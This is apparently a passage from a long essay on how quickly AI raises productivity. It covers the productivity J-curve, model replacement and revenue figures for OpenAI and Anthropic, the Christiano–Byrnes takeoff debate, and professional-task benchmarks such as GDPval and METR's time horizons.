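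Some of the effect may also have gone unmeasured. Sytsma (2025), in *The Dynamics Behind Artificial Intelligence's Impact on Productivity Growth*, explains that when statisticians miss an improvement in quality, they treat the higher price as inflation and so understate real output. Advanced economies were also shifting toward work such as health care and law, where output is hard to count.

Productivity growth picked up in the second half of the 1990s, about 25 years after the microprocessor, and most economists now credit information technology. Arena Magazine points to retail, wholesale and logistics, where companies such as Walmart rebuilt their supply chains around data. It attributes the pickup to easier-to-use software, computer networks and new management practices. Of these, only the new management practices are reorganisation, since software and networks made the computer itself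 more capable. The history of the computer, like that of the motor, therefore doesn't show whether the delay came from firms that were slow to reorganise or from technology that was unfinished.

The surge faded in the mid-2000s. Productivity growth in American manufacturing had also slowed earlier, from 5.3% a year in the 1920s to about 2% between 1929 and 1937, although the Depression makes that drop hard to interpret. Reorganisation should produce a temporary surge, because moving the machines into a better order raises a factory's output once. After most factories have done it, growth slows again, though output stays higher.

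### The productivity J-curve

Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson argue that the way productivity is measured exaggerates both the early disappointment and the later recovery. As Sytsma explains their theory, national accounts treat a new factory as an investment, which adds to output in the year of construction. When a company redesigns its procedures and retrains its staff, the accounts treat much of the spending as an ordinary cost, although the benefits may last for years. A new general-purpose technology requires a lot of this complementary investment, so measured productivity first dips or stagnates and then climbs, in a J shape.

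At a hypothetical insurer with 100 employees, each employee's work on claims is worth $100,000 a year to the company. In the second and third years, ten of them clean up records and design a new procedure around an AI system instead of handling claims. In the fourth year all 100 handle claims again, and the new procedure makes each of them 15% more productive.

| Year | Measured output per employee | Output per employee if the redesign counts as investment |
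|---|---|---|
| 1 | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| 2 | $90,000 | $100,000 |
| 3 | $90,000 | $100,000 |
| 4 | $115,000 | $115,000 |

Measured productivity falls by 10% and later rises by 28%, while the corrected figure stays level and then rises by 15%. Measured total factor productivity is also too high in the fourth year. In the accounts, the same staff and equipment produce an extra $1.5 million of output, and all of it counts as greater efficiency. But the company put $2 million worth of work into the new procedure. If that investment needs $600,000 a year to cover wear and a normal return, the true gain in efficiency is $900,000.

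Changes in the amount of hidden investment distort measured growth. If the insurer kept ten people on redesign every year, its measured output would always be too low, but its growth rate would be roughly right. The dip is much shallower for a whole country because companies start at different times. If companies that produce a tenth of national output were in the insurer's second year, total output would be 1% lower.

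The theory is hard to test during the dip, because an insurer whose redesign will fail has the same figures in the second and third years as one whose redesign will succeed. Weak productivity is therefore not evidence that strong productivity will follow. A convincing test would follow the same firms for several years before and after they adopt AI and record their spending on reorganisation. Sytsma cites a 2023 study of Chinese manufacturers by Gao and Feng, in which a 1% increase in the use of AI raised a firm's total factor productivity by 14.2%. That is implausibly large as a general effect, and a single average cannot show whether productivity dipped first.

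Sytsma also compares the components of American productivity growth in 2010–2019 with those since 2023. The contribution of additional equipment rose from about 0.3 to 0.9 percentage points a year, and that of a more skilled workforce from 0.2 to 0.4. Total factor productivity improved only modestly. This pattern is consistent with an early stage of the J-curve, in which data centres count as investment and most reorganisation does not. It is equally consistent with AI having done little so far for the firms that use it, and Sytsma says the comparison does not establish a cause.

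### How far the comparison holds for AI

As with the electric motor, the largest gains from AI probably require reorganisation. An insurer that speeds up drafting but not approval has done much the same as the mill at Taftville. In *The Anthropic Economic Index report*, Appel, McCrory and colleagues (2025) studied how businesses use Anthropic's models and concluded that complex tasks depend on giving the model the right background information. They suggest that the bottleneck for some firms may be the cost of modernising their data and reorganising so that they can collect this information.

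The physical obstacles are much smaller for users of AI. A mill needed motors, wiring, a power line and often a new building, whereas an office with computers and an internet connection can try a new AI model on the day it comes out. Employees usually need no special training. An insurer can also run a new procedure alongside the old one without waiting for a building to wear out. Most of the new equipment is on the supplier's side, in data centres and power plants, and Sytsma cites a forecast that data centres' electricity demand will more than double by 2030.

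AI may also do some of the work of its own adoption. Appel and colleagues credit the economist Anton Korinek with the observation that AI could work out how to use a new technology in an unfamiliar setting, as skilled workers did in the past. Electric motors could not help redesign factories, and engineers spent much of two decades learning how to do it. But a model that proposes a new claims procedure in an afternoon saves little time if the managers who would lose staff under it take months to agree.

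Adoption figures seem to show that AI is already spreading faster than earlier technologies did. Appel and colleagues report that 40% of American employees used AI at work in 2025, twice the share of two years earlier. The personal computer reached its first mass-market buyers in 1981 and took another 20 years to reach most American homes. The internet took about five years to reach the level of adoption AI reached in two. They also report that electricity took more than 30 years to spread from cities to farm households, but this comparison is less useful because farms were unusually slow to get it. By 1930 only 10% of farms had electricity, although it already supplied nearly 80% of factory power.

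One weakness of these comparisons is that Anthropic sells AI, but a more serious one is that they count users. Devine describes electric motors as common in American manufacturing by the early 1890s, yet in 1899 they supplied only 5% of the power used in manufacturing. A survey of whether factory owners used a motor would have made electrification look fast a generation before it had much effect on productivity. The rapid spread of AI shows that access is not the main obstacle, but it is little evidence of how many firms have reorganised their work.

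Later adopters may also move faster than the pioneer did. Britain did not build most of its national grid until 1929 to 1933, but by the end of the 1930s its factories were about as electrified as American ones. David and Wright attribute this to a latecomer's ability to adopt a mature technology without repeating the pioneer's mistakes. Japan similarly shortened its period of steam power. If a few insurers work out a good way to settle claims with AI, their competitors may need much less time to copy it, provided they can find out how it works.

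Economists also chose both examples knowing how they ended, which introduces selection bias. If ten promising technologies have had no visible effect on productivity after twenty years, and two of them go on to transform production, historians will write about those two. Every case in the literature will then show a long delay followed by a surge, although a new technology in the same position has only a one-in-five chance of one. Selection can also exaggerate the length of the delay, since a technology that raised productivity at once leaves no delay to explain. David and Wright gave a related warning in 1999. They thought the history of the electric motor was a good reason not to dismiss the computer yet, but no basis for predicting that a surge must come or when.

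## GPT-5.5 and its successors: how fast models are replaced and how fast sales follow

Buyers of AI models get to use them for much less time than the many years a factory owner could expect from an electric motor bought in 1901. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 on 23 April 2026. It later set 14 October, less than six months after the release, as the date for withdrawing the model from ChatGPT and from Codex, its programming tool, according to El Balad's *وداعًا GPT-5.5.. أوبن إيه آي تحدد موعد إيقاف النموذج وتطالب المستخدمين بالانتقال* (2026). Developers whose own software calls the model through OpenAI's API can keep using it for now, according to Business Today's *OpenAI to retire GPT 5.5 from ChatGPT, Work and Codex*.

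The table shows how many models followed GPT-5.5. The date for GPT-6 Astra comes from International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases Its Latest Model* (2026). The dates from 22 September to 26 October, except for the withdrawal, come from a list of releases by OpenAI.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 23 April | GPT-5.5 |
| 9 July | GPT-5.6 Sol, for the public |
| 3 September | GPT-6 Astra |
| 22 September | GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna |
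| 29 September | GPT-6.1 Sol, close to Astra's ability at a fifth of its price |
| 7 October | GPT-6 starts to reach all ChatGPT users |
| 14 October | Planned withdrawal of GPT-5.5 from ChatGPT and Codex |
| 26 October | GPT-6.1 Terra, for operating computers at scale |
| By December | GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol |

The table omits models that OpenAI restricts for safety reasons, such as GPT-6 Cyber, which went only to vetted customers on 5 November (CNA, *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*).

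Large organisations move far more slowly. According to Bengio and colleagues, even coding assistants took one to four years to come into wide use. A firm that spent just one year introducing GPT-5.5 would finish in April 2027, six months after OpenAI plans to withdraw the model from ChatGPT.

Other companies replace their models just as quickly. Epoch AI, a research institute, tracks them with its Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. Single benchmarks stop being informative once the best models get nearly everything right, and no model has taken every test. Epoch therefore gives each model an ability C and each benchmark a difficulty D and a steepness α, and assumes that a model's expected score on a benchmark is

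1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D))).

A model scores 50% on a test when its ability equals the test's difficulty, and close to 100% when its ability is much higher. Epoch chooses the values of C, D and α that best fit all the known results together. Models that were run on both an old test and a new one link the two, so a model from 2023 and one from 2026 can be placed on the same scale even if they were never run on the same test. On this scale, Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) has 130 points and GPT-5 (August 2025) has 150.

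The best score on the index has been rising by about 14 to 15 points a year. Between February 2024 and June 2026 the lead changed 17 times, and the median leader stayed in front for about seven weeks. The best score rises by about two points in that time, so a firm that skips one new leader falls only slightly behind. Over six months it rises by about seven points, roughly a third of the gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. The index doesn't measure what those points are worth to a business.

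### Testing again, or just switching

Frequent replacement can slow a firm down because a model that is better on average may be worse at a particular job. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests AI models, compared GPT-6 Astra with the older GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra scored six points higher on its overall index. When Astra did not know an answer, it gave a wrong one instead of declining 51% of the time, compared with 92% for Sol. But on a test of professional tasks from 44 occupations, Astra's Elo rating (a score based on head-to-head comparisons, as in chess) was about 45 points lower than Sol's. By the usual formula, Sol's work would win about 56 comparisons out of 100. In a separate test of long office projects, Astra's analysis was better than Sol's but its presentation was worse. An insurer that uses a model to write letters to customers would have to test the new model on those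 letters to find out whether switching helps.

Switching models also takes some maintenance. Before October, Codex users with a ChatGPT account had to update default settings, custom agents, scheduled tasks and any scripts that call GPT-5.5 by name, according to El Balad. OpenAI's *A model guide for the GPT-6 family* (2026) includes advice on adjusting prompts, the written instructions that users give a model. None of this is hard, but at a bank or hospital each change may need somebody's approval.

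However, a firm can keep most of what it builds around a model, such as its data connections and checking procedures, when it switches to a new one. OpenAI automatically moves ordinary ChatGPT users' conversations to the new default model. Webtekno's *OpenAI, GPT-6.2 Astra ve GPT-6.2 Sol Modellerini ChatGPT ve Codex’e Getirdi* reports that developers could call GPT-6.2 through the API on the day of its release. Those still on GPT-5.5 could choose when to move.

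A firm that already uses AI also benefits when prices fall. GPT-6 Astra cost $10 per million tokens (pieces of words) of input and $50 per million of output, two and a half times the price of GPT-5.6 Sol. Twenty-six days later OpenAI offered GPT-6.1 Sol, which it describes as nearly as capable as Astra, for $2 and $10. That is a fifth of Astra's price and half that of GPT-5.6 Sol. A firm that had waited for cheaper models could have bought at the lower price, but so could a firm already using Astra, after testing the new model.

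### Install now or wait six months

Suppose an insurer can spend $1 million to bring a model into its claims department. It would spend $800,000 on clean records, software connections and training, and $200,000 on testing the particular model. The system would then save $100,000 a month. The insurer expects a better model in six months that would save $150,000 a month, and it plans over three years.

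| Choice | Savings | Cost | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Install now and keep the first model | $3.6 million | $1.0 million | $2.6 million |
| Wait six months and install the better model | $4.5 million | $1.0 million | $3.5 million |
| Install now and switch after six months | $5.1 million | $1.2 million | $3.9 million |

If the insurer can switch models for the $200,000 price of another round of tests, it should start now, because it would save $600,000 during the six months. The size of the improvement doesn't affect this choice, because the insurer gets the better model after six months either way. It should wait only if it could never change its model, or if switching would cost more than $600,000, for example because it would have to repeat the whole installation.

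For a firm that can't switch models after installing one, the same reasoning applies again six months later, when another model is on the way. If each six months of waiting adds $50,000 to the monthly saving, the best time to install is after a year. If progress is twice as fast, so that each six months adds $100,000, the best time is after 15 months. In this case, faster AI progress delays deployment and the first savings by three months, but the savings are then $350,000 a month instead of $200,000.

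It is unclear how often firms are in this position. A hospital that needs fresh approval for every version is close to it, while an office that calls a model through the API is much closer to the bottom row of the table and should start early. The example leaves out the managers' time that starting early requires. If the same people have to run each round of tests and redesign the claims process, frequent releases could delay the reorganisation even though each switch is cheap.

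### What customers pay

Sales are a partial measure of the lag, because customers usually pay for a model once they use it. Payment follows use especially closely at Anthropic, which earns most of its revenue by charging for usage, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus*.

| Period | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $2 billion run rate | $41 million revenue |
| 2024 | $6 billion run rate | $386 million revenue |
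| 2025 | Over $20 billion run rate | $4.59 billion revenue |
| April to June 2026 | About $6.7 billion revenue | $11.56 billion revenue |
| July to September 2026 | $10 billion revenue | About $17 billion revenue |
| End of November 2026 | $50 billion run rate | |

All the Anthropic figures come from the documents it filed before selling shares to the public. Kahawatungu's *Anthropic S-1 IPO Filing* (2026) gives the second quarter, and Nolan's *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026) gives the third. The OpenAI figures up to 2025 come from statements by its chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, and those for 2026 come from unnamed sources. The third-quarter figure is from a source who spoke to Bloomberg, whose report The Straits Times published as *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026). The second-quarter figure is calculated from the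 growth rate in that report. The November figure is from a Wall Street Journal report, which Hindustan Times published as *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue* (2026).

A run rate projects recent sales over a full year, so it exceeds the past year's revenue whenever sales are growing. OpenAI calculates its run rate by adding revenue from active subscriptions to a yearly projection of recent usage. Four times its third-quarter revenue is $40 billion, while its run rate at the end of that quarter was about $50 billion, and both figures can be correct. Anthropic left its run rate blank in its October filing, but four times its third-quarter revenue is about $68 billion. The two companies have also calculated revenue differently in the past, so small differences between their figures are meaningless.

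Figures from unnamed sources can be badly wrong or badly misunderstood. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reported on 29 September that OpenAI's annual recurring revenue was nearing $70 billion. Ten days later Dina (2026), in *OpenAI revenue gap came from ‘OpenAI’s own investors’*, cited a Financial Times report that put the figure near $50 billion and a Bloomberg report that OpenAI expected to reach $70 billion by the end of the year.

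Together the two companies took in about $27 billion in the third quarter, or $108 billion at a yearly rate. That is about 0.09% of world output, which was $118 trillion in 2025 according to a World Bank figure quoted in Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers*. It is a little under 0.4% of American output, which is roughly a quarter of the world's, although customers in many countries pay it. These percentages only compare sizes, because output statistics count the value that each business adds, whereas an AI company's revenue also has to cover what it buys from others. Even if customers gained five times what they paid, the gain would be less than half a percent of world output.

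### Do sales jump when a better model arrives?

If a lack of ability is what limits the use of AI, sales should rise soon after a clear improvement. Hindustan Times says that OpenAI's sales surged after it launched GPT-6 in September, then stalled, in large part because GPT-6.2 was less well received.

The September surge is hard to see in the published numbers. OpenAI's revenue grew by about 50% from the second quarter to the third. At that pace, it would grow by about 22% in half a quarter, from a yearly rate of $40 billion in mid-August to $49 billion at the end of September. The reported figure was about $50 billion, which is consistent with steady growth without any boost from GPT-6, though the numbers are too coarse to rule out a slow August and a fast September.

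The stall is clearer, because two more months at the earlier pace would have brought the run rate to about $65 billion, but it stayed at roughly $50 billion. That was nearly 20% below OpenAI's internal outlook. New releases in October and November evidently did not bring in enough new spending to sustain growth. Rivals were also releasing models, including Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026).

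Use could have grown even while sales were flat. A customer who moves the same work from GPT-6 Astra to GPT-6.1 Sol, and uses the same number of tokens, pays OpenAI 80% less. If many customers switched in October, they could have given the models much more work for the same money. The total number of tokens paying customers use on each model would be a better measure of use than revenue.

Anthropic's filing offers better evidence about existing customers. At the end of September, the company's net revenue retention was about 900%, meaning that a group of customers was spending about nine times what the same customers had spent a year earlier. Its quarterly revenue had grown about twelvefold over the year. If the retention figure covers all customers, those who were already buying a year earlier account for roughly three quarters of current sales.

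Firms that had already bought the product greatly expanded their use of it during a year in which Anthropic replaced its models several times. This fits the view that existing customers can adopt improvements quickly, and it is evidence against the idea that frequent releases leave most firms waiting. But we can't tell how much of the growth came from better models and how much from giving more employees access. We also can't infer much about typical firms, because five customers supplied about a quarter of revenue in the first nine months of 2026.

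### Why revenue is a poor measure of value

Customers rarely pay as much as a product is worth to them. The insurer that saves $100,000 a month might pay $10,000 to use the model, and only the $10,000 would count as AI revenue. About 100 million people, or 8.5% of ChatGPT's weekly users, pay for it, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026). More than a billion others use it free. When competition lowers prices, customers keep more of the benefit and less of it becomes revenue for AI companies.

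Revenue can also overstate how useful the models are. A firm that abandons a model after a trial has still paid for the tokens it used. Anthropic estimates that 5 to 7% of its 2026 revenue came from customers who were breaking its terms of service. These customers probably include other AI developers who train their own models on Claude's answers, so some of the revenue reflects competition within the industry rather than work in the wider economy.

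Investors also pay for part of the use. In the third quarter OpenAI had an operating loss of $10.9 billion on $10 billion of revenue. Much of its spending may go to research and training for future models, so the loss alone does not prove that OpenAI sells today's models below cost. But without investors' money it would have to charge more, give away less or do less research. Anthropic's loss was much smaller, $567 million on $17 billion of revenue.

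Some of the money invested in Anthropic also returns to its investors as payment for data centres. Daily Sabah's *Anthropic's IPO* points out that Amazon and Google are among Anthropic's top shareholders and also sell it computing power. This arrangement inflates the suppliers' sales more than Anthropic's own, but it helps Anthropic offer more computing power than its customers' payments would cover.

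### Christiano's guesses

Paul Christiano, whose case for a slow takeoff appears above, guessed in 2023 that large general-purpose AI systems would bring in about $1 billion that year, perhaps much more, and were on track for $10 billion within two to three years, if not sooner. OpenAI alone ended 2023 with a run rate of $2 billion, though its revenue over the year was lower because sales were growing. The combined run rate of the two companies passed $10 billion during 2025, at the early end of his range, and OpenAI's alone was above $20 billion at the end of that year. He was roughly right about 2023 and somewhat too cautious about what followed, even if we count only these two companies.

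Christiano also said it was easy to see how the technology of 2023 could earn $10 billion to $100 billion a year with no further progress and no change in regulation. Revenue has since passed the top of that range, but this does not test his claim about the unused ability of the 2023 models, because the revenue comes from far better ones. Nobody knows what GPT-4 would be earning today if development had stopped.

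Christiano wanted to use revenue as evidence about takeoff. On the slow view, AI earns tens of trillions of dollars a year before growth becomes explosive. On the fast view, it earns less than that beforehand, and he supposed that the amount could be anywhere from $10 million to $10 trillion a year, with each of the six tenfold steps equally likely. When revenue reaches $1 billion, it has passed two of the six steps, which rules out a third of the possibilities on the fast view. On the slow view, revenue was expected to pass this level, so the odds should shift toward a slow takeoff by a factor of 3/2. At $100 billion, revenue has passed four steps and the factor is 3. The two companies have now reached that level, so someone who had even odds when revenue was $10 million would now have odds of three to one for a slow takeoff.

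Steven Byrnes, another AI safety researcher, rejected the calculation. He does not think that language models are early versions of the AI that will cause a takeoff, so his belief in a fast takeoff implies nothing about how much they earn. He compared that belief to the law of conservation of energy, which can't be used to predict how fast tritium decays. He also argued that simple AI's ability to earn a billion dollars was obvious in advance, since translation alone is supposedly a $60 billion industry.

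Christiano replied that if such models transform the world before the more powerful kind arrives, that is a slow takeoff, whatever people call the models. Anyone who expects a fast takeoff must therefore think that the models' earnings will level off at some point. He asked why those earnings could reach $1 trillion but not $10 trillion.

The factor of 3 depends entirely on spreading the fast view evenly over the six steps. Sales so far are not evidence against the view of someone who always expected earnings to level off between $1 trillion and $10 trillion. Sales of $108 billion a year rule out the version in which AI remains a laboratory curiosity until shortly before it takes over, and that version had serious defenders. Yudkowsky's milder version, which allows weaker systems to earn good money, is still consistent with everything the two companies have reported.

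## Professional work: expert-level test results and unfinished projects

Revenue alone can't show whether customers leave much of the models' ability unused, because we also need to know how well the models do ordinary professional work. OpenAI built a test to measure that directly. Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) argue in *GDPval* that adoption and growth figures lag what AI can do, so a test made of real tasks can indicate its economic effect earlier.

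### How GDPval works

Patwardhan and colleagues chose 44 well-paid, mostly digital occupations from the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of American GDP. These occupations include lawyers, nurses, financial analysts and film editors, and the people in them earn a total of about $3 trillion a year. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote 1,320 tasks based on their own work, each with a request, any necessary files and a finished product. In one task, a concierge at a private golf club in Hawaii has to produce an illustrated procedure for handling reservations.

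For a published subset of 220 tasks, other experts from the same occupation compared the AI's work with the professional's without being told which was which. The blinding was imperfect. Grok, for example, occasionally referred to itself by name. Each model did every task three times and three people graded each attempt, for a total of 1,980 comparisons per model. A comparison took more than an hour on average. The win-or-tie rate is the share of comparisons in which the grader found the AI's work at least as good as the professional's.

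When OpenAI published the first *GDPval* results on 25 September 2025, Claude Opus 4.1 led with 47.6%, according to Axios' *Bots are elbowing out humans in skill at office work* (2025). The best model scored roughly 74% in the slides that Patwardhan and colleagues prepared for ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference. OpenAI's own figures, published in April in *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (2026), are 84.9% for that model, 83.0% for GPT-5.4, 80.3% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 67.3% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Two human graders agree only 71% of the time, so a two-point difference between models means little, but the rise from 48% to 85% in seven months is too large to be noise.

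### What a win is worth

A client might accept work that loses to a professional's, so a win-or-tie rate doesn't measure the share of work that is acceptable. Patwardhan and colleagues had more experts review GPT-5 work that had lost such a comparison. In 23% of these ratings, the expert preferred the model's version. Experts rated the work "bad" or "catastrophic" about 29% of the time, and in most of the remaining ratings they found it usable but weaker. GPT-5 won 39% of its comparisons, so it lost at most 61%. If 29% of those losses were unfit for use, then at most 18% of all its work was, and about four pieces in five were usable.

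But experts rated roughly 3% of the losses catastrophic, meaning the work would have done serious harm in real use, for example through a wrong diagnosis. That is up to one in 55 pieces of work, and a firm can't tell which without checking them all.

Checking uses up most of the time that the model saves. On average, the professionals needed H = 404 minutes for a task, and an expert needed R = 109 minutes to review the model's attempt. If the model takes M minutes and wins with probability w, and the expert redoes the work whenever it doesn't win, the expected time is

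M + R + (1 − w)H.

For GPT-5, M is about 4.5 minutes and the total is 4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404 = 360 minutes, which saves 11%.

| Model | Win rate | Speed-up if nobody checks | Speed-up with checking and redoing |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 327 times | 0.87 times |
| o4-mini | 29.1% | 186 times | 1.02 times |
| o3 | 35.2% | 161 times | 1.08 times |
| GPT-5 | 39.0% | 90 times | 1.12 times |

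The break-even win rate is about 28%, and OpenAI's models passed it only in 2025. GPT-4o came out in May 2024 and would have slowed down a professional who used it in this way. So the Danish finding of minimal effects on the labour market through early 2024 doesn't need slow organisations to explain it. The models of the time may simply not have been good enough to save much work after checking. (The formula is somewhat harsh on them, because people can keep AI for the tasks it does well, and because somebody would often review a professional's work too.)

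If w is GPT-5.5's 84.9% and the model and reviewer take the same time as before, the total falls to about 175 minutes and the work goes 2.3 times as fast. With a model that never lost, it would go 3.6 times as fast. Nearly all the remaining time would then be spent on checking, which a better model could shorten only if the firm trusted it enough to check less.

### What the tasks leave out

GDPval covers work that a person can do alone at a computer from complete instructions. Patwardhan and colleagues excluded tasks that depend on unwritten knowledge, a firm's own software or conversations with other people. Even within these limits, win rates were highest on tasks of up to two hours and declined steadily as tasks got longer.

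A separate experiment used requests cut to 42% of their original length, without details such as where in the files to find a particular number. GPT-5 did worse, mainly because it struggled to work out the missing context. An outsider hired for the day would probably struggle too, but an employee of several years would know where to look.

Some of GPT-5's ability was also going unused. Over half of its PDFs contained stray black squares, and a general instruction to check its files before handing them in removed them all. Together with similar adjustments, this raised the model's win rate by five percentage points. The Decoder's *OpenAI says top AI models are reaching expert territory* (2025) notes that Claude Opus 4.1 won 45 to 48% of comparisons on PDFs, spreadsheets and presentations but only 14% on plain text. Layout matters to graders, which may help explain this gap, but the plain-text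 tasks also come from different occupations, so layout can't be the whole explanation.

### Scores that rank models against each other

People often quote the results of GDPval-AA as if they measured the same thing. Artificial Analysis runs models on GDPval's tasks, but compares their work with that of other models. In Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark*, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash has a fixed Elo rating of 1600, and Claude Opus 5.5 led in late November 2026 with 1866. By the usual Elo formula, the leader should win

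1 / (1 + 10^(−266/400)) = 82%

of its comparisons with the DeepSeek model. This looks much like GPT-5.5's 84.9%, but no human work enters the calculation. The rating would be the same if both models nearly always beat professionals or if both nearly always lost to them. The margin of error is 26 points either way and the next two models were within ten points of the leader, so even the order at the top is uncertain.

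A drop in this rating needn't mean that a model has lost ability. GPT-6 Astra's rating was about 45 points below that of the older GPT-5.6 Sol, but Artificial Analysis found that Astra took 24 turns (rounds of acting and reading the result) per task, compared with 45 for Sol. Astra may have done worse partly because it stopped sooner.

### Whole projects

Sun, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Agents' Last Exam*, ask why AI does very well on tests but has had little effect on the economy. They attribute this largely to the tests, few of which measure sustained work on real projects. If they are right, part of the apparent lag comes from a mistake about when AI became able to do such work.

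More than 250 experts from 55 fields were asked for projects that had taken them days or weeks. An AI agent (a model with software that lets it operate a computer) gets the instructions, the input files, a virtual machine with the professional programs installed, and up to five hours. Scripts then compare most of its output with the expert's. Often the agent must first meet a basic requirement, and its whole score is zero if it fails. For example, a program that controls a cutting machine must not make the tool collide with anything.

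Automatic grading makes it practical to test new models soon after release. GDPval's method takes some 2,000 hours of expert time per model, about a year's work for one person, while the leading model changes about every seven weeks. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) more closely resembles a hiring decision because it uses about 250 projects from Upwork, a freelance marketplace. But it also depends on human graders, and it covers only 14 of the 55 fields by Sun and colleagues' count.

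The best result in Sun and colleagues' tests came from GPT-5.5 in OpenAI's Codex, which passed every check on 24.0% of the tasks.

| Group of tasks | Number | Passed every check | Average score out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near-Term | 67 | 38.1% | 64.7 |
| Full-Spectrum | 55 | 22.7% | 36.0 |
| Last-Exam | 38 | 0% | 11.2 |

The same model won or tied 84.9% of its comparisons on GDPval. Sun and colleagues put the hardest projects in the group with the 0% result, so that result is less striking than it looks. The middle group is more informative because it includes at least one task from each field. The difference between the last two columns also matters, because an agent that gets two thirds of the way through a project may save an expert a lot of work, even though it counts as a failure under the strict rule.

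Sun and colleagues classified the failures of another agent, Claude Code with Opus 4.7. In about three quarters of them, it had misunderstood the task or chosen a bad approach. The agents lacked specialist knowledge and tended to improvise scripts where a professional would have used the proper program. These failures support the view that the agents lack ability. But the software around a model sometimes made a large difference. GPT-5.4 passed 7.2% of tasks in Codex and 20.5% in OpenClaw, a rival program, so a firm could have nearly tripled the number of finished projects without waiting for a better model. Among well-built systems, however, the choice of model mattered about three times as much as the choice of software.

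Newer models do better, but it is uncertain by how much. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, published in September 2026, lists results on Agents' Last Exam of 59.3% for Astra, 55.5% for Claude Opus 5 and 48.7% for Claude Fable 5. It is unclear whether these are pass rates or average scores. In Sun and colleagues' tests, Fable 5 passed 22.0% of tasks and had an average score of about 40 across the three groups. If OpenAI's figures were pass rates, Fable 5 would have more than doubled its result, so they are probably average scores obtained under somewhat better conditions. In that case, the best average rose from about 45 to 59 within a few months, and the share of projects that agents finish without any error is still well below 59%.

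### One mistake in eleven

The GDP.pdf test has smaller tasks and an equally strict rule. Surge AI, which supplies data to AI developers, wrote its 100 tasks about long professional documents. They come from ten fields, including insurance, law and construction, according to Epoch AI's *GDP.pdf*. An answer passes only if it meets every criterion on a list. In Artificial Analysis' *GDP.pdf Benchmark*, the best model at the end of November 2026, Gemini 4 Neon, passed on 33.4% of attempts.

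One of its examples is a question about which forms of a hereditary disease come from mutations in a certain gene. Gemini 3.5 Flash met ten of the eleven criteria but failed because it wrongly listed a related syndrome as a separate form of the disease. If every task had eleven independent criteria, a model that met each one 90.5% of the time would pass 33% of tasks. A model can therefore score low under this rule even if its answers are mostly right. Whether such answers are useful depends on how hard it is to find the errors.

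Surge AI's blog describes models attempting an insurance claims handler's task, deciding whether a particular storm had damaged a roof. The models placed the house inside the hail zone, although the map showed it outside. They missed hail damage and bird droppings visible in the photographs, then confidently presented their conclusions in a neat table. Surge AI chose the example and has an interest in showing that models need better data, but an insurer would have to redo a claim like this from the beginning.

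### Ten steps in a row

Suppose a project has ten steps, each of which depends on the one before, and an AI does each step acceptably 74% of the time. If nobody corrects anything and the steps are independent, all ten succeed with probability

0.74^10 ≈ 5%.

The 74% is the win-or-tie rate from the ICLR slides. It is only illustrative, since clients would probably accept the work at a higher rate. The calculation also assumes that the parts of a project succeed or fail independently. If the AI tends to either understand or misunderstand a whole project, the failures are concentrated in fewer projects and more projects come out entirely right, up to a limit of 74%.

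The result changes greatly if somebody checks each step. If a reviewer catches every failure and lets the AI try again once, with the same chance of success, each step succeeds with probability 1 − 0.26² = 93%, and the whole project with probability 50%. A second retry raises that to 84%. The model's ability is the same in all three cases, so the difference between finishing 5% and 84% of projects comes from the review procedure, which firms have to design and staff themselves. In practice the gain would be smaller, because reviewers miss some failures and a model often repeats its own mistake.

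### How long a task AI can complete

METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, measures a model's ability by the length of the tasks it can complete. It times skilled people on a set of tasks, most of them in software, and finds how a model's chance of success falls as the tasks get longer. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which it has a 50% chance of success. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), METR put this at 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, an hour for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 214 minutes for GPT-5 and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5. A correction two months later reduced the values for recent models by up to 20%.

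The measured speed of progress depends on the starting date. In METR's data, the length of tasks that AI models can complete has doubled about every 196 days since 2019, every 131 days since 2023 and every 89 days since 2024. In *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute found a doubling time of 4.2 months for METR's 80% horizon, the task length at which a model succeeds four times out of five.

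Few employers would accept work that fails half the time, and the horizon is much shorter at higher success rates. Suppose a model has a 50% horizon of 16 hours and an 80% horizon one fifth as long. Its odds of success are then 1 to 1 on 16-hour tasks and 4 to 1 on tasks a fifth as long. METR's method uses an S-shaped curve like the one in Epoch's index, so each further fivefold reduction in task length multiplies the odds by four again. The last column shows how long the model's successors would take to reach the same success rate on 16-hour tasks if horizons double every four months.

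| Success rate | Longest task at this rate | Wait until 16-hour tasks reach it |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 16 hours | None |
| 80% | 3 hours 12 minutes | 9 months |
| 94% | 38 minutes | 19 months |
| 98.5% | 8 minutes | 28 months |

If a kind of work needs 98.5% reliability, 28 months pass between the first impressive demonstration and a system that firms can use. An economist who counts from the demonstration would call this a deployment lag, even though no firm was slow to adopt the system. Faster progress shortens this wait. If horizons doubled every 89 days, it would fall to about 20 months.

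METR's tasks can no longer measure the strongest models well. An early version of Claude Mythos Preview had a time horizon of at least 16 hours in spring 2026, and METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026) calls measurements above 16 hours unreliable with the current tasks. Extending the method to other professions is difficult because more benchmarks would first have to report how long their tasks take people, as *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on AI agents, points out. Until they do, a doubling time of four months describes mainly software work, and insurers or lawyers should be careful about applying it to their own work.

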